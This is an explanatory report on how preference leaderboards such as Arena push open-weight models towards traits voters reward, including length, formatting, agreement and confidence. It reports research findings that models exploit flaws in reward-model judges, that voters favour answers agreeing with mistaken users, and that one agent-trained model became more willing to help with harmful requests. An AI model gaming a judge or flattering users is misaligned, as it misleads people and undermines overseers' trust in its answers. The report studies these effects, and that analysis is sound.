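# How hobbyist preference leaderboards shape the dispositions of open models

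## What are preference leaderboards, and who votes on them?

A preference leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by what people choose rather than by test scores. The largest one, Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to a prompt they wrote and asks which is better. Other rankings use less direct signs of preference, such as how much text people generate with a model, how often they download it, or how many of them "like" it. Language models that anyone can download appear in all of these rankings.

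Developers read the rankings too, and some train their models on the votes. A developer who wants a high ranking has a reason to build models that win votes, and people choose answers for many reasons besides accuracy. They may prefer an answer because it is warm, because it agrees with them, or because the other model declined to help. So the rankings might push open models towards traits that no developer stated as a goal. Whether they do is the central question of this report.

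### Open models and where their manner comes from

An open-weight model is a language model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access. People outside the company can retrain an open-weight model, blend it with another or remove its tendency to refuse requests, then publish the result under a new name, which they can't do with a closed model. The altered copy competes for attention in the same rankings as the original.

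Developers build a language model in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled manner, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. In the second stage, called post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, and then on comparisons between better and worse ones. Much of what a user would call the model's character comes from this stage. A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves, such as refusing certain requests, agreeing with the user or consoling someone who sounds upset. Dispositions differ from abilities, since a model may be able to write a gruesome murder scene and still decline to do it.

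The comparisons used in post-training are called preference data. They record which of two answers people chose, and they are expensive to collect. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, published in July 2023 by LMSYS, the research group behind Arena, cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2 alone. With it, LMSYS released 33,000 conversations with votes attached.

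Even a large set of comparisons covers only a small fraction of the answers a model could give. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The reward model scores new answers automatically, and the developer adjusts the main model towards answers that score well. Voters' preferences, including ones they might not defend, can therefore affect the model's answers in conversations they never saw.

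### What counts as a vote

Blind comparison sites, or arenas, count people's votes between two answers to the same prompt. Of all the acts that public rankings count, this one carries the most information, since the voter has at least had both answers on the screen. But nobody asks afterwards whether the code ran or the advice worked. People also vote early in the conversation. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.3 turns per conversation in data collected up to January 2024, so most votes followed a single exchange.

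Roleplay charts are for people who write interactive fiction with a model playing one or more of the characters. Some charts collect votes or reviews. Others rank models by usage, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, publishes counts of this kind. Usage has one advantage over votes, which is that it reflects whether people keep coming back to a model. But it also reflects price, so a model can climb just because it is free for a month. Long stories also inflate the count, because chat software usually resends the story so far with each new message. One person with a long story can therefore outweigh many people who tried the model for an evening.

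A third kind of leaderboard scores willingness to answer, and its rankings depend on the maintainer's choice of questions instead of votes. The maintainer asks each model questions that many models decline, then records how far it complies. The UGI Leaderboard (short for "Uncensored General Intelligence") is a prominent example. The score does not measure whether anyone wanted the answer or whether declining would have been the better response.

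Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, also displays the number of downloads and likes for each model. Downloads show interest but not satisfaction, since someone who deletes a model after ten minutes adds as much to the total as someone who uses it for a year. An automated system that fetches the same files every night adds much more. A like is a deliberate sign of approval, but it takes one click, and people can like a model without having run it.

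Only the arenas ask the same person to compare two models' responses to the same request. Differences between models on a download or usage chart reflect their behaviour, but also their fame, their price and, for people who run models at home, whether they fit on a graphics card.

### One battle, from prompt to rating

Suppose a visitor to Arena writes that her sister has stopped answering messages, and asks whether to visit unannounced. Two answers appear side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". One opens with sympathy and encourages the visit, while the other suggests sending a short letter first. The visitor then votes on the two answers, in a comparison called a "battle".

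According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's votes over time, the platform, not the visitor, picks the two models in each battle, and it changes its sampling as models arrive and retire. In June 2025 the company, then called LMArena, said that it showed new models and highly rated ones more often than others, and that over 40% of battles included an open model.

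If the first answers leave her undecided, she can continue the conversation with both models. Then she clicks a button to choose the better answer, call a tie or mark both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes, so their reputations don't influence her choice. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes count towards the ranking only if they were cast while the models were anonymous. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, but Arena keeps those votes for research.

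Since March 2026, Arena has converted a tenth of its direct chats, in which a user talks with one chosen model, into battles between two models drawn at random. In May it began to count the resulting votes towards the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two biases in these votes: users favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat had an advantage. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. The prompts in these battles are also longer and harder, and more of them involve coding, so counting these votes changed the mix of questions behind the ranking as well as the number of votes.

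For each battle, LMSYS's 2023 data release included the two model names, the full conversation, the vote, an anonymised user number, the language, some tags for unsafe content and the time. It had no field for the voter's reason, so if the visitor chose the first answer, nobody can tell from her vote whether she preferred its sympathy, its advice or its layout.

Arena discards some votes before computing scores. Under rules tightened in July 2025, it keeps only a limited number of battles for each of the most repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model disclose its identity, which removes a further under 4%. Since September 2025, it has also filtered out voters whose choices look statistically arbitrary.

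The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It assigns each model one number, the arena rating, written R. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-(R_A - R_B)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of decisive votes, meaning those in which the voter picked a side. The exponent is -100/400, or -0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%. Chiang and colleagues write the same relation with e in place of 10. Multiplying their coefficients by about 174 converts them to the 400-point scale familiar from chess.

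Arena used to update scores the way chess ratings are updated, but it now fits them all together. It finds the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. It also gives less weight to battles between models that appear often, so popular pairings do not dominate the result.

The resulting rating is purely relative. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction about which model people will prefer. A rating can therefore show that people preferred a model's answers to the alternatives on offer, but not that the answers were good. Visitors can vote that both answers are bad, but the scale has no point below which a model counts as bad.

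The second is how closely the leading models score. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general text ranking from Arena (2026) with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the next model. By the formula, a 7-point lead means winning 51% of decisive votes. Against the model in fifteenth place, which had 1,493 points, the leader should win 55%. It should win 63% against the cheap DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had 1,436, and about 78% against IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, which had 1,305.

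If a trait such as a friendlier opening line lets a model win 52% of battles against an otherwise identical copy of itself, that edge is worth 14 points under the formula. That would lift the model in fifteenth place level with the one in fifth. Arena attaches margins of error to its scores, so neighbouring places mean less than they seem to. Still, over millions of votes, a preference too faint for any single voter to notice can move a model ten places.

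### Who votes

Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, within LMSYS, a research collective that also made the early open model Vicuna. It opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. In September 2024 it moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the move as a graduation. The founders turned it into a company in 2025 and raised $100 million in seed funding. In January 2026 Arena dropped the "LM", short for language model, from its name because it also ranked models that make images and video.

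Arena has grown very fast. At the start of 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported over 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some conversations took place in modes without voting. The votes also cover much more than chat, and the text ranking of November 2026 used only 9,241,799 of them, across 427 models.

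Arena sells evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so its customers include companies whose models it ranks. Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company also passes some visitor feedback to developers to help them build better models.

Arena describes its voters only in broad terms. Its FAQ mentions AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They are unpaid, which the company considers a strength because it believes people who vote out of interest vote with care. In the early data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. In November 2026, Arena (2026) classified 3,086,586 of its text votes, a third of the total, under software and information technology. That is far more than software's share of work overall, so people who work in software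 may be overrepresented among voters. However, the figure counts votes rather than voters, and people in other fields also ask software questions.

The French government runs a smaller arena for French speakers, and its team has been more open about who uses it. Participation is voluntary, and *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, so their preferences may not match those of other chatbot users. The team also warns that visitors may write short, simplified prompts to test a model rather than to get something done. Arena attracts users in much the same way, through curiosity and a free service, so its users probably lean in the same direction.

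The word "hobbyist" therefore describes some of these rankings better than others. It fits people who run models on their own computers, publish altered versions and argue over which one writes the best fiction. They often know a great deal about the models and use them for many hours. On Arena, the word fits mainly because voters are unpaid amateurs at judging models. A professional programmer fixing a real bug casts the same kind of vote there as a teenager trying to get silly answers from two chatbots.

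In the same announcement, Angelopoulos likened voting on Arena to democracy and told users that they were "guiding AI towards your values". The comparison is generous, because an election has a roll of voters who each vote once, while Arena invites people to vote as often as they like. Voters in an election also know roughly what they are deciding. The visitor with the silent sister was looking for advice, and had no way of knowing that her vote might help settle how sympathetic the next open model will be.

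## How does a ranking come to change a model's behaviour?

Votes and download counts affect a model only if a developer acts on them, and developers can do so in four ways. They can enter several versions of a model in an arena and release the one that scores best. They can train on the prompts or votes that an arena publishes. They can train against a reward model trained to predict people's choices. Or they can start from an already popular model and keep most of its behaviour.

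A ranking tends to make models with certain traits more likely to be released, used or built upon. This is usually called selection pressure. A trait can spread this way just because it tends to go along with whatever the ranking counts.

### Releasing the variant that wins

Towards the end of post-training, a developer usually has several candidate models, which differ in their data or training settings and each do best on different tests. One way to choose between them is to enter them all in Arena under codenames.

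For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from Arena between January and March 2025 and traced the codenamed models to their makers. Meta had 27 private variants in the main arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 in the ranking for models that read images. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Nearly all of Google's tests involved its closed Gemini models, so the main example involving open models is Meta's testing, which included a version of Llama 4 Maverick with a notably chatty personality.

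Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a company that enters its own open-weight models in Arena and suspected that Arena was showing them too rarely. They disclose this, but it makes Cohere a party to the dispute.

Their complaint was largely about luck. An arena rating rests on a limited number of votes, so it contains random error, and the highest of several ratings probably owes something to a fortunate error. The more variants a company tests, the luckier its best one is likely to be. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, with variants scattered around 1,200 points, testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary elsewhere in the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from only 10 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the simulation.)

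The researchers then tried it on the real Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, entered as if they were different models, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two candidate versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which did well in Cohere's internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, then still called LMArena, rejected most of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that the simulated gains depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. The company estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade to zero as new visitors voted. It also denied favouring big companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed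 and that larger ones entered more models because they made more. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. The score differences between identical copies look like ordinary noise, and new votes correct for an early fluke. But near the top of the ranking, where models are crowded together, even 11 points can move a model several places.

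But this dispute is about inflated scores, which are a separate matter from a model's behaviour. A million more votes would make a score more accurate without changing the model. The two candidates for Aya Vision 32B, however, were different models. If the 38-point gap between them was real, which is uncertain because the margins of error overlap slightly, then voters preferred something about one of them, and a company that released the winner would also release whatever voters preferred about it.

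LMArena made much the same point in its own defence. It argued that any sizeable boost has to come from substantial improvements in the model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. But if voters prefer a more flattering model to a better one, the same process selects the flattering one.

### How far picking a winner moves a trait

A short calculation gives a sense of scale. Take one trait, such as how readily a model offers sympathy, and measure each variant's trait and score in standard deviations from the average variant. Assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Roughly, this means that both follow bell curves and that the average trait rises in a straight line with the score. A variant whose score is s standard deviations above average then has, on average, a trait r × s standard deviations above average. A developer who keeps the best of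 N variants gets the highest of N scores, so:

expected shift in the trait = r × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

The expected maximum of ten draws is 1.54, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a shift of 0.3 × 1.54, or 0.46 standard deviations. A model at that level offers sympathy more readily than about two-thirds of the variants. The table gives the shift, in standard deviations, for other numbers of variants and other correlations. All the correlations are illustrative rather than measured.

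| Variants tested | Expected maximum | Shift if r = 0.1 | Shift if r = 0.3 | Shift if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.12 |

Most of the effect comes from the first ten variants, so a company can get most of it with fewer than Meta's 27. But the straight-line assumption could easily be wrong. Voters might like a little sympathy and find a lot of it cloying. Picking winners would then push the trait towards a middle value and no further.

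Random error in the scores weakens the effect. If it accounts for half the variance in measured scores, a true correlation of 0.3 falls to about 0.21 (0.3 times the square root of one half), and the shift from choosing among ten variants drops from 0.46 to 0.33. The noise that worried Singh and colleagues therefore inflates scores but makes selection on traits less efficient. Collecting more votes on each variant before choosing makes the scores more accurate and the chosen model a closer reflection of voters' tastes.

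A standard deviation may also be small in absolute terms. If ten candidates from the same training run all refuse between 4% and 6% of borderline requests, a shift of half a standard deviation will be hard to notice. The shift matters more if a company repeats the selection and starts each generation from the last winner. Four rounds of 0.46 add up to about 1.85 standard deviations, provided that new variants differ as much as the old ones and voters' tastes stay the same.

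### Training on prompts and votes

With private testing, a developer can only choose among models it has already made. Training on arena data can produce behaviour that none of those models had, and the effect depends on which part of the data the developer uses. Prompts determine what the model practises on, while votes add information about which answers people liked.

Google trained Gemma 2, an open-weight family from 2024, partly on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations that LMSYS had collected through its chat sites. According to the family's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), Google didn't use the answers in that set. A larger model wrote most of the answers that Gemma 2 learned from. The visitors' questions therefore influenced the training, but Google got no judgements of the answers from this dataset. Google did care how voters would judge the result, and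 the report advertises a Chatbot Arena score of 1,218 for the 27-billion-parameter version, ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B on 1,206.

Companies with models in Arena also receive prompts that the public never sees, because each battle sends the visitor's question to two models. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from its share of battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had 29.7% between them. Another 41 models with more permissive licences, which the researchers classed separately as "fully open-source", had 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of battles and that the 8.9% figure left out families such as Llama and Gemma. Together the two classes had 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models count as open.

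Past prompts are good preparation for future ones because visitors repeat themselves. Of the single-turn prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how much arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model in three ways, with arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They kept the rest of the training the same. They then tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. The version without arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons. The version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the version with none. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% without arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

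LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the 112% figure is not evidence about Arena itself. That is true but incomplete, because ArenaHard rankings closely follow Arena's across models in general. The match may be looser, though, for a model that has just trained on the same kind of prompt. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of familiar questions from that of well-liked answers. It does show that arena data can make a model much better at Arena-style questions without improving its performance on a standard knowledge test.

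In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same NVIDIA base model into a chat assistant, and real voters compared the results in an arena built for the study. Each agent then received the data from its own model's battles (between 213 and 276 per model), including the votes but no hint of what they might show, and had three more days to improve the model.

The most direct way to use such data is preference optimisation. For each battle, the training makes the model more likely to write the winning answer and less likely to write the losing one, while limiting how far it moves from the original model. Nine of the ten agents ran some form of this in the second stage. When people voted again, eight models had closed part of the gap to NVIDIA's own assistant, which was made from the same base. The median gain across all ten was 28 points, after adjusting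 for length and formatting.

The agents drew different conclusions from the votes. Some noticed unfinished answers, repetition or needless refusals, and revised their training to fix them. One decided that length was "the only lever" and pushed its model towards longer answers. It had some reason to, since the longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. But length did not explain everything, as one model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about as long as before, and another shortened its answers by two-fifths and kept its place. The changes also made one model much more likely to help with harmful requests.

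Huang and colleagues caution that the agents also had extra time and computing power, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the votes. Each agent ran only once. But the records of what the agents did leave little doubt that some of them read the votes, formed a theory of what voters liked, and changed a model's habits to match.

### Training against an imitation voter

Developers can also use a reward model or AI judge in place of the voters. The simplest judge needs no additional training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer can show an ordinary language model a question and two answers, and instruct it to pick the better one while ignoring their length and order.

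NVIDIA went further for Nemotron 3, its family of open models, and trained a judge model on people's choices. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on the smallest model in the family, describes the procedure. NVIDIA started with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and trained it on the commercially usable part of Arena's public release of about 140,000 votes, a separate preference dataset called HelpSteer3, and some synthetic safety examples. The judge reads a conversation and two possible replies, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each reply, rates each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and gives a score from 1 to 6 comparing the two. During training, it lost reward in proportion to how far its scores were from those in the data.

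NVIDIA then used the judge to train Nemotron 3 Nano. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. Judging every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and had the judge compare each one with the next, in both orders. An answer's basic reward was its average score against its two neighbours, and training made answers with higher rewards more likely.

The practice continued through 2026. For a larger model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA again trained a judge on parts of the Arena release, along with newer preference data. It used the judge throughout reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good answers, rather than only at the end. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) records that NVIDIA reused the preference data from Nemotron 3 Nano, including Arena votes, for another model.

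NVIDIA combined voters' preferences with goals of its own. It gave Nemotron 3 Nano a bonus during training for keeping its answers and reasoning short, which cut its verbosity by 30% with no loss of accuracy. For Nemotron 3 Super, it also gave the judge written principles to guide the model on safety and on how it describes itself. A developer can train partly on arena votes and correct for tastes it doesn't share, but only for those it has noticed.

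Reward models also imitate voters imperfectly. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models' predictions with actual arena votes on 376 general prompts, excluding ties. A proprietary reward model predicted the voter's choice 74% of the time and a public one 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On coding prompts, the public one was right only 57% of the time. The votes themselves may be part of the problem. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) reports an attempt to learn, from 3,325 of the published Arena comparisons, which of five leading models voters favoured for each kind of prompt. The result was barely better than guessing.

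A model in training learns the judge's mistakes along with its good judgments. If the judge overrates confident answers, training will make the model sound more confident than any voter wanted. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models exploit such weaknesses more often, especially when the judge is smaller than the model it is grading, so NVIDIA built a bigger judge. Training this way can therefore exaggerate voters' preferences or add new ones that no voter had.

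Reward models are ranked too. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different reward models to see which led to answers that people preferred. They put these versions on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes in six days. *CHARM* (2025) proposes calibrating reward models with Arena scores. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls LMArena-style tests a critical indicator of whether a model has really aligned with human preferences. A reward model that agrees with Arena voters looks better on such tests, which gives other developers a reason to choose it, even some who have no interest in Arena.

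### Building on what is popular

Hobbyists can't afford to train a language model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune an existing one (train it a little further on their own examples), merge it with others, or compress it. The result, called a derivative model, keeps much of the original's behaviour, especially in areas the new training doesn't cover.

The *SystemGemma2 2B model card* on Hugging Face is a modest example. It describes a version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with one change, support for system prompts, which are standing instructions that a user can set before a conversation. The new model presumably kept the habits Gemma 2 acquired in training, which was partly on visitors' prompts from LMSYS. But the card doesn't show that the developer chose Gemma 2 for its popularity. The reason may have been its Arena score, its small size, or just its lack of system prompts. Of the four routes,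 this one has the weakest evidence that a ranking was the cause.

If popularity guides which base model developers build on, it can change the behaviour users encounter without changing any base model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one base model refuses 10% of borderline requests and another refuses 2%. If half of all derivatives are built on each, and they refuse at the same rate as their base, the average refusal rate is 6%. If the less cautious base then tops a leaderboard and four-fifths of new derivatives are built on it, their average refusal rate falls to 3.6%.

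Large developers also use well-regarded open models, though less directly. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA stopped comparing its model's answers with one another and had its judge compare each one with a fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, a strong open model from Google. The new model doesn't copy Gemma's text, but it is rewarded when the judge prefers its answer to Gemma's, so Gemma's strengths and weaknesses affect what it learns. One agent in the RSI Arena study used another model more directly by training on answers from NVIDIA's own assistant, although its final model did not use that data.

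### Which routes are open to small developers

Private testing is the hardest method for hobbyists to use. LMArena said in its reply that any developer could do it, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But a developer needs several finished models to choose from, and a hobbyist with one graphics card seldom has them. Larger companies also got more data back. According to Singh and colleagues, Arena's policy at the time let a developer that ran its model on its own servers keep every prompt Arena sent, while one that relied on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving its models.

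Published votes are free to download, though some come with limits on commercial use. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues promised to release 100,000 votes for research. Using them can also be inexpensive. Each agent in the second stage of RSI Arena was allowed 500 hours of graphics processor time, and one stopped after ten. A university group or a determined amateur with some savings could afford that much computing.

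Small reward models are just as accessible to hobbyists, though NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter judge is far too large for a home computer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, used an 8-billion-parameter reward model that anyone can download, and collected no votes for this step. It tracked progress by using the same reward model to score answers to Arena-Hard prompts.

Fine-tuning a small, popular model is the cheapest option, and many hobbyists do it at home. It also gives them the least control over voters' influence, because they have no practical way to tell which of the base model's habits came from votes and which its developer chose.

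## Do arena voters reward flattery, warmth and showy formatting?

Training on votes can only give a model tastes that the votes contain. Voters give no reasons, so researchers infer those tastes by comparing winning and losing answers. Most of this work uses two sets of votes that Arena has published, one from the summer of 2024 and one from April to July 2025. The results seem to conflict, partly because researchers use words such as "sycophantic" and "positive" to mean different things.

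### Telling flattery from warmth and agreement

Take the visitor who asked whether to drop in on her silent sister unannounced. An answer that opens with "You're clearly a caring sister" flatters her, since the model has almost nothing to base the praise on. "I hope you two can sort this out" is warm but doesn't praise her. "Yes, go and see her" agrees with the plan she seems to favour, and "Thank you for sharing this" is just polite. A model can do any of these without the others, for example by praising her but rejecting the plan, or by approving the plan curtly.

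Agreement is the hardest to judge because users are often right, and a model that confirms a correct sum isn't being sycophantic. Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing at the expense of accuracy or good advice, so measuring it requires some idea of what a good answer would have been, which many studies don't establish.

Some researchers distinguish between these traits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an AI judge gives each conversation two ratings on a nine-point scale, one for how flattering the chatbot is and one for how much it agrees with the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism.

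### Forty traits in 10,000 conversations

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, testing 40 traits on 10,000 English conversations from Arena's 2024 data. For each trait, an AI annotator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the two answers in each battle and either picked the one that showed more of the trait or marked the trait as not applicable. The researchers then checked how often the voter had chosen the answer with more of the trait.

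Their measure, called strength, multiplies two numbers. One is relevance, the share of battles in which the annotator picked one answer as showing more of the trait. The other is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far two sets of choices agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

strength = κ × relevance

Here p_o is how often the annotator and the voter picked the same answer, and p_e is how often they would do so by chance. p_e is 50% because the software shuffles the answers before the annotator sees them. Kappa then simplifies to 2 × p_o - 1. It is 0 if the answer with more of the trait wins half the time, 1 if it always wins and -1 if it always loses.

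For example, the annotator saw a difference in structured formatting, such as headings and lists, in 71% of battles. The more structured answer won 62% of the votes in those battles, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.24. Multiplying 0.24 by 0.71 gives a strength of 0.17, the highest of all 40 traits.

The table gives the same figures for other traits. The win rates follow from the published kappas and leave out ties.

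| The answer that... | Battles where the trait applied | Share of votes it won | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 30% | 68% | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 |
| uses more bold and italics | 60% | 57% | 0.08 |
| agrees more with the user | 11% | 66% | 0.04 |
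| has a more enthusiastic tone | 18% | 59% | 0.03 |
| compliments the question or prompt | 17% | 57% | 0.02 |
| has a friendlier tone | 36% | 53% | 0.02 |
| is more empathetic | 26% | 54% | 0.02 |
| agrees even if the user is wrong | 5% | 65% | 0.02 |
| is more polite | 42% | 51% | 0.01 |
| uses more emojis | 2% | 54% | 0.00 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | 27% | 41% | -0.05 |

Measured by strength, voters favoured long, well-organised answers and were close to indifferent to warmth. But strength is lower for traits that seldom differ between the two answers, such as agreement. The annotator saw a difference in agreement in only about one battle in nine. In those battles, the more agreeable answer won 66% of the votes, a higher share than the better-formatted answer won when formatting differed. The annotator saw a difference in friendliness three times as often, but it had little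 effect on the vote.

The row for agreeing with a mistaken user is the closest to sycophancy in the full sense, and the 65% figure is worrying. But it is based on around 500 battles and on an AI annotator's opinion of when the user was wrong.

Findeis and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other collections of human judgements. MultiPref contains 10,000 conversations judged by both experts and non-experts, and PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations on controversial topics. Politeness had a strength of 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM, compared with 0.01 on Arena. Empathy scored 0.10 in both, compared with 0.02 on Arena. Agreement scored slightly lower than on Arena, at 0.00 and 0.01 compared with 0.04. So Arena's voters cared less about politeness and empathy than the other judges did, though the difference may owe as much to the questions as to the people, since sympathy is little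 help with a practical problem such as a broken spreadsheet formula.

Some developers use AI judges in place of voters. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo judged the same conversations as the humans. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The strength of structured formatting rose in the same order, from 0.22 among experts to 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer who trains against a judge like this may end up with a showier model than human voters would have produced.

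### Why these figures don't reveal what voters wanted

All of these figures are correlations, as Findeis and colleagues stress. A longer answer usually has more headings, examples and facts, so headings would get a positive score even if voters cared only about the facts. The annotator also tended to rate the same answers as more correct, more structured, longer and more confident, so the rows of the table overlap heavily.

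Differences between models add to the problem. Suppose strong models happen to use many bullet points and weak ones don't. The strong models will win most of their battles, so bullet points will look popular even if every voter ignores them.

The annotator also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 101 battles by hand for ten of the traits. When they and the annotator both considered a trait relevant, they picked the same answer 95% of the time for verbosity, 89% for structured formatting and 87% for politeness, but only 64% for factual correctness, which makes the 0.11 for correctness shaky. The researchers didn't check the annotator against human judgement on compliments, agreement, friendliness or empathy, the traits that matter most for flattery.

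The effects are modest even at face value. The highest strength score was 0.17 on a scale from -1 to 1. When one answer was better formatted, the other still won 38% of the votes.

### Holding length and accuracy fixed

When traits overlap, economists usually estimate how much each one adds to the chance of winning while holding the others constant, much as they would work out what buyers like about a car. The results are in logits, where 0 means an even chance. An advantage of 0.1 logits wins about 52.5% of votes, and 0.4 logits wins about 60%.

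*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analyzes Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using an AI model to classify the tone of each answer as positive, neutral or negative. In the simplest version of the analysis, a positive answer had an advantage of 0.177 logits over a neutral one, enough to win 54% of the time. When tastes were allowed to vary with the kind of prompt, the advantage fell to 0.054 logits, or a 51% win rate. Voters generally liked a positive tone, but the effect was weak or slightly negative for coding questions.

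Caoui's positive category includes both flattery, such as "insightful question", and general warmth, so the 51% is an average over things that voters may feel differently about.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, added a control that Caoui lacked. They had an AI judge score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore style, tone and length. Their data covered 128,317 English battles between 105 models. For a voter with average tastes, and with everything else equal:

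- An answer scoring 7 for accuracy beat one scoring 3 in 73% of votes, and a perfect score beat a 7 in 57%.
- An answer about three times as long won 60%. (The exact step was one standard deviation of length on a logarithmic scale.)
- An answer with a table won 54%, and one with emojis about 52%.
- A positive tone won 51%, which was only just distinguishable from no effect at all.

Extra headings and lists added almost nothing by themselves, and bold text added only a little. Much of the apparent preference for formatting in the Feedback Forensics figures may therefore be a preference for longer or more accurate answers, which also tend to be more heavily formatted. The preference for length is ambiguous too, because Caoui warns that longer answers are often more complete, and an accuracy score doesn't fully capture completeness.

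Small effects can add up. Under this model, adding a table, some emojis and one standard deviation more of headings, bold text and both kinds of list would gain an answer 0.39 logits, as much as tripling its length. That gain is for a voter with average tastes, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that tastes in decoration vary widely. About 46% of users dislike emojis and 42% dislike tables, while only 9% prefer shorter answers. Longer answers are therefore a safer way for a developer to seek votes than more decoration.

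(Most votes in the data have no link to the same person's other votes. Some of the disagreement between users could therefore be one person wanting a table on Monday and a plain sentence on Tuesday.)

In the Feedback Forensics data, the more confident answer won 62% of the time. But both economic studies, one by Caoui and one by Fradkin and colleagues, found that assertive answers did slightly worse than neutral ones, by about 0.05 logits. Tentative answers did worse still, by 0.22 logits in Caoui's estimate and 0.10 in the later study. Voters seem to dislike hedging more than they like assertiveness. Training on these votes could therefore teach a model to drop caveats, including the ones a user needs.

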